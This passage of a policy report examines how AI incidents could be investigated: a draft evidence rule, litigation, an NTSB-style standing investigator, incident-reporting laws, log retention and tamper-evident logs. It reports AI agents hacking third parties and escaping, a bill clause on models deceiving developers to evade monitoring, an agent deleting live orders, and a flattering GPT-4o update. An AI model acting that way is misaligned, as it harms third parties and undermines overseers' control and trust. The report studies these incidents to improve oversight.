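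Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* reports that the judiciary's Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules voted 8–1 in May 2025 to publish a draft rule on machine-generated evidence, with the Justice Department dissenting. Some commenters saw no problem yet for the rule to solve. The American Civil Liberties Union and others replied that parties were already using AI evidence without experts, especially in criminal cases. Most commenters thought the phrase "machine-generated" was too broad.

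The committee's revised draft, which Furman's report reproduces, covers only "artificial intelligence". The draft would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence. In exceptional circumstances, a judge could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests. The opponent would have to receive reasonable notice. Under the accompanying note, judges should consider what records the system keeps and deletes, whether anyone can reproduce or audit the output, and whether independent evaluators have had access.

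The rule would probably not affect most chat transcripts, because a party usually offers a transcript to prove what the model wrote, not that the model was right. It would matter more for a classifier's conclusion that hundreds of accounts belonged to one Chinese lab, or for Claude's finding that 9.2 million transcripts contained only four serious incidents. To use such a result in court, a developer would normally need someone who could defend the method. One drawback of the narrower definition is that it would probably exclude conventional accounting software such as Horizon.

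Rule 707 is not in force. In May 2026 the committee decided not to publish the revised draft for comment and arranged to consult technical experts in the autumn. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that no version could take effect for more than three years. More recently, Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* described officials as "inching toward mothballing" the judiciary's AI rules project.

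A companion draft, Rule 901(c), deals with forged evidence. A party who claimed that AI had fabricated an item would first have to give some evidence of the fabrication. The other side would then have to show that the item was more likely than not authentic. The committee is holding this draft in reserve because judges have seen few such disputes. Only 15 of 931 judges surveyed had faced one, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026).

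### Delay, settlement and silence

Courts are slow, so a developer may have retired a model by the time a jury hears about it. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and the parties spent the first months disputing which court should hear the case. A federal judge sent it back to state court in September (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*).

Supporters can reply that a judge can order a company to preserve evidence long before trial, and that courts can try a few representative cases first. Juries in New Mexico and California found social media companies liable for harm to minors in March 2026, and a federal test trial was due in June, according to Bloomberg Law's *Federal MDL Trial Tests Liability for Social Platforms* (2026). Those cases still took years, and a preservation order doesn't help a regulator who must decide this week whether a model is safe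 to leave on the market.

Many lawsuits never produce a finding because the parties settle. In October 2024, lawyers filed what they describe as the first US wrongful death suit of its kind against an AI company, Character.AI. In January 2026, the company and Google agreed to settle that case and several others without disclosing the terms, so no jury decided what the chatbot had contributed to the deaths.

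The Horizon case shows that a settlement need not hide everything. The Post Office agreed to pay the claimants £57.75 million days before Fraser's judgment, but the trial had already finished and he published his findings anyway. An earlier settlement might have prevented this. State attorneys general can insist on publishing documents as part of a settlement, but a bereaved family may settle without publication because they need the money or want privacy. Even a case that reaches trial may produce only a jury's verdict, with little explanation of how the system failed.

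Litigation also gives companies a reason to say less after an incident. OpenAI published an unusually frank account of the warnings it missed before the Hugging Face intrusion, and within two months state attorneys general were citing its admissions against it, a risk that other companies' lawyers will have noticed. A company can also have its lawyers commission the investigation, as OpenAI did with CrowdStrike, and then argue that legal privilege protects the results.

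The law limits some of these incentives. Federal evidence rules bar plaintiffs from using a later safety improvement to prove earlier negligence or a defect, although California courts allow it in strict liability claims like the Raines'. Judges can also reject a claim of privilege. In 2020 a federal court ordered Capital One to hand over a security firm's report on the bank's data breach. The bank's lawyers had commissioned the report, but the court found that the bank would have needed a similar one anyway. Privilege doesn't protect the underlying logs, but a plaintiff who gets only the logs has to pay experts to reconstruct what the company's investigators may already have worked out.

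## The case for a standing neutral investigator

The parties to a lawsuit can settle, or a court can decide who has to pay, before anyone has explained how an AI system failed. Some researchers and campaigners therefore want a permanent public body whose only task is to find out why serious incidents happen.

Supporters of a standing investigator start from the principle that a party to a dispute should not choose who examines it. OpenAI chose METR, set the period under review and agreed to the questions. In a lawsuit, each side picks its own experts. A standing investigator would open a case when an incident met conditions legislators had written beforehand, whether or not the company wanted an inquiry.

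Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research organisation, argued for a standing neutral investigator in The Guardian in September 2026. Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* quotes their complaint that, as far as they knew, the only people to examine the Hugging Face intrusion "did so at OpenAI's discretion and with its consent". They wrote that no US agency had both the mandate and the expertise to investigate the technical facts and the company's conduct.

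Supporters also expect a permanent body to get better with practice. METR has worked under different terms at OpenAI and Anthropic, so its reports don't all cover the same questions. An investigator that asked the same questions each time could compare the answers. Arnold and Llerena noted that agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all hacked third parties in separate incidents. One body with access to all three companies could find out whether these incidents had a common cause.

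*An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024) made a similar case two years earlier. It credits transport accident investigations with finding root causes that regulators then used to write life-saving rules, and recommends an independent agency to investigate significant AI incidents in the same way.

Other groups have asked for one-off inquiries. MacKenzie's *AI Policy Leaders Urge Trump Administration to Investigate OpenAI Security Incident* reports that, after the Hugging Face intrusion, a coalition urged the administration to open an independent investigation with outside auditors. Public Citizen asked Congress to investigate in *An Open Letter to Members of the United States Congress* (2026). Either inquiry could begin without a new agency, but its staff would disperse afterwards, and whether to investigate would have to be argued again after the next incident.

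### How the US National Transportation Safety Board works

The usual model for an AI investigator is the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates aviation and other transport accidents. Congress created it in 1967 and separated it from the Department of Transportation in 1975, so that it could criticise the department's regulators without answering to them. The president nominates its five members and the Senate confirms them, and no more than three may belong to the same party. It employs about 400 people.

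An airline must immediately notify the US National Transportation Safety Board of any accident that kills or seriously injures someone or substantially damages the aircraft. The same duty applies to some events that hurt nobody, such as a fire in flight. The board has to investigate civil aviation accidents, but it can choose which road accidents to take on.

The airline must then preserve the wreckage, the flight recorders and all related records until the board takes custody or releases them. Until then, people may disturb the wreckage only to rescue someone, protect the public or prevent further damage. Investigators can enter the site, test parts and inspect records. The board can also subpoena documents and witnesses, take testimony under oath, and ask a federal court to enforce its demands.

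With a staff of 400, the board cannot employ an expert on every engine, so it borrows outside experts through what it calls the party system. It invites organisations whose products, staff or activities were involved in the accident, such as the airline, the engine maker and the pilots' union. The Federal Aviation Administration, the regulator, takes part by right. Each party sends technical staff, who work in specialist groups under a board investigator. Parties may not send lawyers or anyone who represents claimants or insurers. The parties help to gather and check the facts and may propose findings, but the board's own staff write the analysis.

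The parties also have to keep quiet about the investigation. In 2024, while the board was investigating how a panel blew out of a Boeing 737 Max 9, a Boeing executive gave reporters non-public details and speculated about the cause. Boeing remained a party, but the board stopped sharing investigative information with it.

The board publishes a short preliminary report, usually within about a month. Later it opens a public docket containing the factual evidence, including interview transcripts, test results and the specialist groups' reports. Outsiders can check this evidence, often before the board has reached a conclusion. By law, the board cannot include cockpit voice recordings in the docket, but it may publish the relevant parts of a transcript.

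Finally, the board members vote on the probable cause and on safety recommendations, typically one to two years after the accident. They can't enforce the recommendations, which Dixon and Frase point out is the job of regulators, such as the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration for cars.

Nobody may use the board's report, including its analysis and finding of probable cause, as evidence in a lawsuit for damages, but the investigators' factual reports are admissible. A victim's family can show a jury the board's measurements of a cracked turbine blade, but it needs its own expert to testify that the crack caused the crash. Engineers from the airline and the engine maker can therefore help establish the cause without the board's conclusion becoming evidence against their employers. This protection is somewhat limited, because detailed facts often make the cause fairly obvious.

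The NTSB model fits accidents better than deliberate misuse. If the US attorney general, after consulting the board's chair, concludes that an intentional criminal act may have caused a crash, the FBI takes over as lead investigator. Congress added this rule in 2000, after the difficult investigation of TWA Flight 800, which exploded off Long Island in July 1996 and killed all 230 people on board. The FBI suspected a bomb or a missile and ran a criminal inquiry alongside the board's for 16 months, but found no evidence of a crime. The board eventually concluded that fuel vapour had exploded in a tank, most likely because of a short circuit.

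An AI investigator would often face the same uncertainty, because in many disputes the parties disagree about whether a person misused the model or the model failed by itself. If Congress copied the NTSB's rule, the new body would lead the investigation of incidents like the Hugging Face intrusion, but might have to hand cases like the theft of Mexican government data to the police. It could still give the police technical help, as the NTSB does for the FBI.

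### What the AI proposals would create

Arnold and Llerena's proposal is the closest to the NTSB. They want a federal body that can compel documents and testimony, examine the AI systems involved and bring in outside experts such as METR. To reassure developers, they would limit each investigation to the incident that triggered it, protect certain confidential information by law, and give one agency priority so that companies don't face several inquiries into the same facts. LawAI reported that at a later event on escaped agents, Arnold called for both mandatory incident reporting and the ability to investigate to be in place before the next major incident.

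Reporting and investigation depend on each other, since an investigator can't open a case it has never heard of. Dixon and Frase illustrate this with crashes involving automated driving. The highway safety agency investigated 42 crashes that probably involved driver assistance systems between 2016 and 2021. After it ordered companies to report such crashes, it recorded 522 in less than two years. These numbers aren't strictly comparable, because recording a crash takes much less work than investigating one and the number of equipped cars was growing. The increase still suggests that regulators had been unaware of many crashes.

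Dixon and Frase want companies, professionals and members of the public to be able to report AI incidents, and they want the law to require companies to report the most important ones. They would also require companies to design systems that support investigations, just as aircraft carry flight recorders. They leave most of the details, including which incidents a company must report, to further research.

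The most developed bill in Congress, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), provides for reporting but not for an investigator. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it in July 2026. Under the bill, a developer would have 72 hours to report a "critical safety incident" to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The term covers four things:

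- someone gaining unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), changing them or stealing them
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which the bill defines as a single incident with more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage
- loss of control of a model
- a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe

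The Hugging Face intrusion would probably count as a loss of control, although the bill doesn't define the phrase. Most disputes over misuse would fall outside the list. A hacker who jailbreaks a model and steals a country's tax records hasn't accessed the weights or deceived the developer on the model's behalf, and the damage may be well under $1 billion. The developer wouldn't have to report the case, even if people disagreed about it afterwards.

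A report would have to give the date, the reason the event qualifies and whether it involved the company's internal use of the model. The Under Secretary could require more information by regulation and would have to review each report, but would get no subpoena power to find out what the developer had left out.

The FRONTIER Act would give outside auditors strong rights. The largest developers would have to hire a licensed "independent verification organisation", which could demand unredacted records and access to staff. The organisation would report to the government and the developer at the same time and describe any limits on its access. METR's team at OpenAI had no such rights. But these auditors would assess how a company manages catastrophic risk in general, and the company would still choose which licensed auditor to hire.

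Another part of the bill could affect disputes like the one over Claude Fable 5. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) explains that the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90. The developer could ask for a rapid hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. This would let the parties argue about the facts, but only after the government had acted, and no neutral investigator would collect the evidence.

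The FRONTIER Act grew out of a longer discussion draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), which the same two sponsors released in June. Under the draft, developers would have reported accidents to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department body that tests frontier models, which would also have licensed the auditors. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that some in the industry objected to the auditing and data-sharing requirements. The draft allowed 15 days for an incident report. The sponsors cut this to 72 hours in the FRONTIER Act, which they introduced two days after OpenAI acknowledged its role in the Hugging Face intrusion.

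Utah could run a smaller experiment. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy exempts selected companies from some rules while it monitors how their products perform. StateScoop's *Should states treat AI incidents like aviation accidents, and investigate?* describes a framework that Michelle Sipics wrote for the office at the Aspen Policy Academy, a training programme. Officials, developers and industry experts would investigate harmful incidents together, looking for root causes rather than violations, and participating companies would pledge to publish the findings. Utah has some leverage because companies want the exemptions, but developers outside the scheme would have no obligation to cooperate with investigators.

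| Proposal | What triggers it | Powers | Confidentiality | Who does the work | Liability and other inquiries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dixon and Frase | A "significant" AI incident, still to be defined | Duty on companies to build in ways of recording data | Standard disclosures, adjusted for privacy | An independent agency | Recommends safety rules; use in lawsuits left open |
| Arnold and Llerena | Clear legal triggers; inquiry limited to the incident | Compelled documents and testimony; examination of systems | Legal protection for some information | Federal staff and outside experts | One agency takes priority over duplicate inquiries |
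| FRONTIER Act | Four kinds of critical safety incident | Mandatory reports; no subpoenas | Access for officials who need to know; anonymised yearly summary for Congress | A new Commerce Department office | Fines of up to $1 million a day per violation; state attorneys general can opt in to receive reports |
| Aspen framework for Utah | Direct harm from generative AI in the state's exemption scheme | Companies' consent | Companies pledge to publish findings | Officials, developers and industry experts | Prevention before enforcement |

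Congress has not passed any of the federal bills. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* lists the bill as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in mid-September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. Any bill that hasn't passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse and would have to be reintroduced.

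Two other bills deal mainly with collecting reports. The *AI Incident Reporting Act*, which Representative Nathaniel Moran of Texas introduced in the U.S. House in June, would have the Commerce Department decide which developers and models could pose significant risks and therefore fall under its reporting requirement. AIP's *Secure AI Development Act of 2026* (2026) lists a July Senate bill on tracking AI security and safety incidents.

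The newest proposal would create something closer to a standing investigator. DiMolfetta (2026) described it in *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board* on 18 November, after a series of technology outages. The US had a Cyber Safety Review Board from 2022 until the government dissolved it in January 2025. A board that Congress wrote into law would at least be harder to abolish.

States have moved faster than Congress on incident reporting, but their laws don't provide for an investigator either. *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* (LaRoche, 2026) observes that state laws require developers to report safety incidents but don't specify what investigation should follow or what evidence the developer must keep. The FRONTIER Act, if passed unchanged, would replace the incident-reporting rules in laws such as California's SB 53 with a single national system that also lacks an investigator.

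### When the parties are in different countries

A national investigator can summon domestic companies but has little power over foreign ones. In the dispute over model copying, an American agency is very unlikely to obtain the training records of the Chinese lab Moonshot by subpoena. The Chinese government would also have little reason to accept the agency's findings.

Cybersecurity specialists have worked on this problem for years. In February 2017 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, called for an independent organisation that could investigate attacks by states and publish the evidence. He compared it to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. Microsoft wanted it to include experts from governments, companies, universities and civil society.

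RAND's *Stateless Attribution* (2017), which Microsoft funded, proposed a Global Cyber Attribution Consortium that would exclude governments. Technical experts from companies and universities would work with specialists in law and international policy to investigate major cyberattacks with the victim's cooperation. They would publish their evidence, methods and level of confidence so that others could challenge the result, but they would not punish anyone.

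Each design has a serious drawback. If governments take part, an accused state can dismiss the findings as its rivals' work or try to block them. If they don't, the consortium loses access to intercepted messages and informants. It might then often be able to clear a suspect but not identify the culprit, as happened when private researchers studied the Olympic Destroyer malware.

Neither body exists. The main reason seems to be that the most capable governments had little to gain. A state with good intelligence can already choose when to make an accusation to suit its diplomacy, and an independent body would take away some of that choice. States that carry out attacks don't want one. Security companies have the necessary skills, but they compete with each other and sell to governments that the body might have to accuse. No treaty obliged anyone to provide evidence or money, either.

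States can sometimes create an international body that names perpetrators, as they did with the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). A joint investigation by the OPCW and the United Nations blamed the Syrian government for an April 2017 sarin attack, and Russia then vetoed the investigation's renewal in the UN Security Council. In June 2018 the OPCW's member states, none of which has a veto there, voted 82 to 24 to let the organisation identify those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria.

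The new Investigation and Identification Team issued its first report in April 2020. Syria had refused to cooperate, so the team worked from interviews, satellite images, weapon fragments and samples that others had collected. It concluded that there were reasonable grounds to believe that the Syrian air force had carried out three chemical attacks on Ltamenah in March 2017. Its evidence included traces in the sarin consistent with the way Syria had made its own. A year later the member states suspended Syria's voting rights in the organisation. The team has also blamed the Islamic State group for an attack, which makes it harder to accuse the team of investigating only one side.

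The team had advantages that a cyber or AI body would lack. Nearly every country had joined a treaty that banned the weapons, and the OPCW already had inspectors, approved laboratories and a budget. Syria had also declared its stockpile in 2013, so chemists could compare the samples with it. No equivalent treaty covers copying or misusing AI models, and governments don't agree on which acts one should ban. Developers also haven't deposited reference copies of their models with anyone.

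Aviation offers a more cooperative precedent. Under an annex to the Chicago Convention, the treaty that governs international aviation, the country where an aircraft crashes leads the investigation. The countries that designed, built, registered and operated the aircraft can each send a representative. Ethiopia therefore led the investigation of the 2019 crash of a Boeing 737 Max near Addis Ababa, and the NTSB took part for the United States. Investigators from both countries agreed that Boeing's flight control software had pushed the nose down after a sensor gave false readings, but they disagreed about why the sensor failed. The Ethiopians blamed electrical faults dating from the aircraft's manufacture, while the NTSB thought a bird had probably hit the sensor. The NTSB also said the Ethiopian report should have covered the crew's actions more fully. Access to the same evidence narrowed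 the dispute, but the remaining disagreements followed national interests fairly closely.

Proposals for AI have been less specific. In May 2023 OpenAI's leaders suggested an international authority that could inspect the most powerful systems and require audits, again on the model of the nuclear agency. Scientists from China and Western countries, meeting in Venice in September 2024, called on governments to set up ways to share incident reports and plan for emergencies. The OECD has published a common format for reporting AI incidents. These measures could give an international investigator access and comparable data, but none would create a team to decide between two governments' accounts of an incident.

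### Whether such a body could do the job

The most practical worry is staffing. Few people can read the reasoning of a frontier model's agents and tell which explanation of an incident fits, and AI companies can pay them far more than a government can. The work also takes a lot of computing. *OpenAI's Models Went Rogue. Investigating Them Required More AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports the reviewers' warning that their reliance on OpenAI's models could weaken the investigation. A public body would need money for such tools and, preferably, access to another company's models.

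Neither is certain under the present bills. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* states the problem with one of them in its title. That bill would have the Secretary of Commerce appoint an Under Secretary, who would have large responsibilities for licensing and rule-making as well as incident reports.

Supporters reply that the NTSB has always borrowed expertise. A small AI board could investigate only the worst incidents, include the developer's engineers as parties, and hire METR or a university laboratory to check their work. This is sensible, but RAND researchers warned in a 2000 study commissioned by the NTSB that the board was overstretched and that parties facing lawsuits had conflicting interests. They recommended using more outside experts. Relying on parties would probably be a bigger problem for AI, because several companies and universities understand jet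 engines, but only the developer knows how it trained a particular model.

A new body might also add another inquiry where there are already several. Hugging Face reported the July intrusion to law enforcement, several attorneys general took an interest, and a Senate subcommittee held a hearing. Arnold and Llerena's priority rule would help if it also covered evidence. If one body collected the logs and published the facts, the others could start from the same record. But priority among federal agencies wouldn't stop a state lawsuit or a foreign regulator, and prosecutors would still want control of any case that looked like a crime.

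Developers worry about leaks and lawsuits. An investigator's files could contain customers' conversations, unpatched security flaws and details of how a company trains its models. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, warned in the institute's *Tracking AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* that sweeping reporting mandates could burden developers, produce little useful information and lead to litigation. He favoured a narrower focus on critical incidents, which is close to what Arnold and Llerena want for investigations.

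The NTSB has long managed to publish detailed evidence while withholding cockpit recordings. Then people used AI to recreate the voices of the dead pilots of Flight 2976, and the board temporarily restricted access to its docket, according to Best AI Tools' *AI recreates voices of dead pilots*. Removing the most sensitive item from a file no longer guarantees that nobody can reconstruct it from the rest. An investigator of AI incidents would have to assume that a capable model might be able to complete a redacted jailbreak prompt. The investigator would probably have to publish less than the NTSB does, so the public would have to take more on trust.

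Barring the findings from damages suits would make companies more willing to talk, but it would also help them avoid paying, so victims' lawyers have good reason to oppose it. The NTSB's compromise of admitting the facts and excluding the conclusions might suit AI incidents less well, because juries would usually find it harder to interpret a 200-page transcript than a cracked turbine blade. Families with little money would depend on experts to repeat analysis that the public had already paid for.

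Capture, in which an agency comes to serve the industry or politicians it should be watching, is harder to guard against. Many of the investigators would come from AI companies and might hope to return to them. Placing the investigator inside a regulator creates another conflict. If CAISI tested a model and found it safe, CAISI should not then investigate why the model caused harm. The FRONTIER Act's Under Secretary would have a similar conflict, since that official would license the auditors and receive reports of incidents those auditors failed to prevent. Congress avoided this conflict in transport by separating the NTSB from the regulators.

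Separation offers less protection from a president. The White House dismissed Alvin Brown, the NTSB's vice chair, in May 2025, and in June 2026 the Supreme Court ended removal protections for agency officials. A law can still guarantee that the body exists, require it to publish its evidence and limit how many members come from one party, but a president who disliked its findings could replace the people who wrote them.

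Critics also doubt that a method designed for investigating aircraft crashes can work on software. Unlike wreckage, a model may change overnight when its developer alters its instructions or safeguards, so a finding about last month's version may not apply to the current one. A report that took two years would describe a product that customers no longer used.

AI models change quickly, but the causes investigators usually look for change less. OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents were different models, yet both companies were running hacking tests from which the agents could reach the open internet. A recommendation to have someone independent check the network before every such test would still apply after those models were replaced. Software is also easier to preserve than wreckage because a company can copy it. A duty to preserve evidence from the first hour would require the developer to keep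 the exact model, instructions and settings involved, but would still let it update its product. Investigators could partly meet the demand for speed by issuing a preliminary report after 30 days, as the NTSB does, though that would have been too late for officials deciding whether to cut off access to Claude Fable 5.

No design can force a hostile state to admit investigators. Bashar al-Assad's government refused access to the OPCW's Investigation and Identification Team, which still reached findings using evidence from victims and other countries. The same approach would work for some AI disputes. If a Chinese lab were accused of copying an American model, an international team could examine the American developer's account records, question the resellers and test both models for suspicious similarities. It could then report what that evidence established and note that the accused lab had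 refused to provide its training data. Refusal alone would prove little, because an innocent company might also decline to show its most valuable secrets to foreigners. After Assad fell in December 2024, the new Syrian authorities began to cooperate with the OPCW, which gave investigators a chance to check the evidence they had preserved for years against what they could find in Syria.

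## Whether the records can be obtained and trusted

The OPCW was able to return to its Syrian cases because investigators had kept evidence from attacks several years earlier. By contrast, the log of what an AI system did may be kept for only 30 days. Investigators need to know which records to ask for, whether anyone kept them and whether they are accurate.

### Which records help to find a cause

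Ezell and colleagues sort the causes of an incident involving an AI agent into system factors, contextual factors and cognitive errors. They adapted this framework from fields such as aviation, where investigators trace an accident back from a crew member's mistake to the working conditions and company practices behind it.

System factors stay the same from one use to the next. They include the training data and feedback, the learning methods, the system prompt (instructions the model receives with every request) and the scaffolding (the ordinary software that connects the model to users and tools). One bad system factor can cause a class of incidents. In May 2025, for example, a change to the system prompt of xAI's chatbot Grok led it to bring up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations.

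Contextual factors are specific to one use of an agent. The task may be vague, the agent may have more permissions than it needs, or the information it relies on may be wrong, missing or malicious. For example, a customer service agent might usually give good advice but fall back on generic answers when a rate limit stops it from looking up a customer's orders.

Cognitive errors are failures in observation, understanding, decision-making or action. For example, a coding agent adding card payments to a website might overlook existing code (observation), fail to grasp that subscribers pay every month (understanding), build its own card form when a safer one is available (decision-making), or leave out error handling (action). The term describes the agent's behaviour and doesn't imply that it thinks like a person.

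System and contextual factors make cognitive errors more likely, and the errors come just before the harm. In the wholesaler's account of how the orders were deleted, the agent mistook a live table for a test table, which is an error of understanding. It did so because someone had left the test setup connected to the live database, a contextual factor. The scaffolding then ran the command without checking it, a system factor. An investigator would need different records to establish each of these.

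| Records | What they mostly help to explain | What to put in an incident report | What to keep for investigators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | All three kinds of cause | Redacted logs, or the relevant parts that aren't sensitive | Complete inputs and outputs of the model and every other component, with times and anonymised user and session identifiers |
| System documentation and access | System factors; also needed to reconstruct the incident | Links to public documentation, the exact model and system version, settings such as random seeds | Training and evaluation details, a log of changes to each version, and a secure way for investigators to use the system |
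| Tool information | Contextual factors | Each tool's name, version, functions and access requirements | What the agent tried to do with the tool, what came back, how it got access, any errors, and the tool's state before, during and after |

In the activity logs, the user's prompts and the outside material the agent read mostly relate to context, while the scaffolding's logs relate to system factors. The model's written reasoning and its actions can help identify all three kinds of cause.

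Even complete records may not identify the cause. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model excessively flattering. The company had all the training records, but could say only that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, "may have played a part" in combination. Good records rule out many explanations, but investigators may still have to run experiments to choose between the rest.

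### How long the records last

In May 2025, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, for up to two years if it had detected a violation of its usage policies, and longer if the law required. Ezell and colleagues similarly recommend a default period that the company extends when an incident needs investigation. They also suggest longer storage for riskier uses, such as agents that make purchases or help with financial decisions.

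This arrangement best preserves records of misuse that the developer's monitoring caught. If a classifier misses an attack and the victim discovers it six weeks later, the ordinary logs may already be gone. People often notice problems that automated monitors miss. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of failures in generative AI cloud services in which people reported 38.3% of the incidents. Most of those failures were presumably technical faults, and covert misuse may be even harder to detect automatically.

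Under zero-retention agreements, OpenAI and Anthropic don't store the data of approved customers, typically businesses with confidential material. If one of these customers has an incident, investigators have to rely on the customer's own application logs and whatever traces the agent left elsewhere. Ezell and colleagues accept this limitation because they think strict eligibility rules could keep out many of the people likely to misuse the service. Such rules help less with accidents and with attackers who take over an approved customer's account.

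Records are harder to obtain when someone runs an openly released model on a machine they control. The developer has no log, and the user decides whether the software keeps one and can wipe the disk afterwards. Investigators may be able to seize the machine, or obtain billing records and stored disk images if the user rented a server. Otherwise they have only what reached the victim, which may not even show that the attacker used AI.

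A court can order a company to stop deleting records, but it can't bring back those already deleted. Keeping everything for years would prevent that loss, but the logs contain huge numbers of private conversations that hackers could steal.

### What the law requires companies to keep

The EU AI Act has the most explicit logging rules, though they don't yet apply. *Article 12* of the Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. "High-risk" covers uses listed in the Act, such as hiring, and AI in certain regulated products.

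Article 12 requires logs of events that help to identify risks and monitor the system. It sets minimum contents only for certain biometric systems. Their logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, what input produced a match and who verified the result. For other systems, it doesn't expressly require a company to log prompts, outputs or the full text that a model received before it acted. A company could arguably comply and still lack the record that would settle the wholesaler's dispute.

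Article 19 of the EU AI Act, reproduced on the law firm Mishcon de Reya's page *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, requires the developer of a high-risk system to keep the logs it controls for at least six months, unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise. Companies that use the system have a similar duty. According to the IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, most mid-sized companies have retention policies but often can't show that these cover their AI systems or that anyone knows how to retrieve the logs.

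In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed these logging and retention rules. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the listed high-risk uses and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), systems already on the market by then will mostly be exempt until someone significantly changes their design, but systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

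The European Commission's *Article 73*, on reporting serious incidents, requires the system's developer to investigate without delay. But to preserve evidence, the developer must inform the authorities before its investigation alters the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. Engineers who retrain a model to see whether a fault disappears, for instance, could destroy the only version that had the fault.

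Article 73 bars a company from carrying out an investigation that alters the system until it has informed the authorities. The company doesn't need their permission, and the article doesn't require it to keep an unaltered copy. Because the ban applies to investigations, a company might also argue that it doesn't cover emergency repairs.

It is also unclear how many systems Article 73 currently covers. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* gives its starting date as 2 August 2026, and the Omnibus didn't postpone it. But Article 73 applies only to high-risk systems, and the Omnibus did postpone the rules that define which systems count as high-risk. This suggests that the duty will cover few or no systems until December 2027, even though it formally takes effect earlier.

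The European Commission's AI Office has stronger powers over some companies. If the same company made both the model and the system built on it, or if the system is part of a very large online platform, the office can usually order the company to retain data, explain its systems and admit inspectors, who may seal records during a visit. A company that obstructs the office can face daily penalties of up to 5% of its average daily income or turnover. These powers help once the office knows of a problem, but they don't require a company to have kept its logs until then.

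### What the law requires companies to report

Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have a separate duty under the AI Act to document and report serious incidents. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, explains how to meet it. Signing is voluntary, and OpenAI and Anthropic signed while Meta refused. Signatories promise to report the chain of events as far as they can reconstruct it and to analyse the root cause. They also promise to keep their incident documentation for at least five years, but this doesn't cover ordinary conversations unrelated to an incident.

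California's SB 53 requires much less detail. A developer must give the date, explain why the event qualifies as a "critical safety incident", describe it briefly and say whether it involved the company's internal use of the model. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act originally covered only incidents linked to very large harms, but Sidhu and colleagues report that the final version adopted California's definition.

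| Rules | Deadline for the first report | Required content | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement; 10 for a death; 15 otherwise | The first report may be incomplete; a complete one must follow | Formally in force since August 2026, but the high-risk rules start in December 2027 |
| EU code of practice | 2 days for critical infrastructure; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach; 10 for a death; 15 for other serious harm | Chain of events, the model's involvement, the response and a root cause analysis, with updates until a final report | Voluntary, for general-purpose models with systemic risk |
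| California, SB 53 | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Date, why it qualifies, short description, whether internal use was involved | In force since January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | 72 hours | Date, why it qualifies, short description | Takes effect in January 2027 |

The deadlines differ less than they seem, because each one starts running only when the company learns of the incident or has reason to believe it happened. A company with poor monitoring can therefore report an incident long after it happened without breaking the rule.

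The definitions probably matter more. In California, loss of control of a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, so the Hugging Face intrusion wouldn't qualify on that ground, though it could still qualify under the clause on models that deceive their developers. New York's definition has the same gap.

Forms can also produce vague answers. Sidhu and colleagues found that the European Commission's template has a field for an incident's end date but doesn't define the term, so one company might give the day it repaired the system and another the day the harm stopped. The template also has fields for what went wrong and the likely cause, but leaves the root cause for the final report. Sidhu and colleagues ask reporters using their own template to mark dates and numbers as known, estimated or unknown, which takes little effort and keeps early guesses from being treated as official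 facts.

None of these four sets of rules requires a company to send its raw logs with the first report. Investigators have to ask for them, and by then someone may have had weeks to alter them.

### How a log can reveal later edits

Sidhu and colleagues recommend that companies store logs so that outsiders can detect unauthorised changes. A common method is a hash chain. A hash function turns any text into a short fingerprint, and even a small change to the text produces a different one. The software calculates each entry's fingerprint from that entry and the previous fingerprint, so changing an entry changes its fingerprint and every one after it.

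A toy version is simple enough to check by hand. Let A be 1, B be 2 and so on up to Z, which is 26, and add up the letters in the entry. Multiply the previous fingerprint by 7, add the letter total, and keep the last three digits. The chain starts from zero. Here are three entries from the wholesaler's ordering assistant:

| Entry | Letter total | Calculation | Fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clerk's request: CLEAR TEST ORDERS | 182 | 0 × 7 + 182 = 182 | 182 |
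| Agent's command: DELETE LIVE ORDERS | 178 | 182 × 7 + 178 = 1,452 | 452 |
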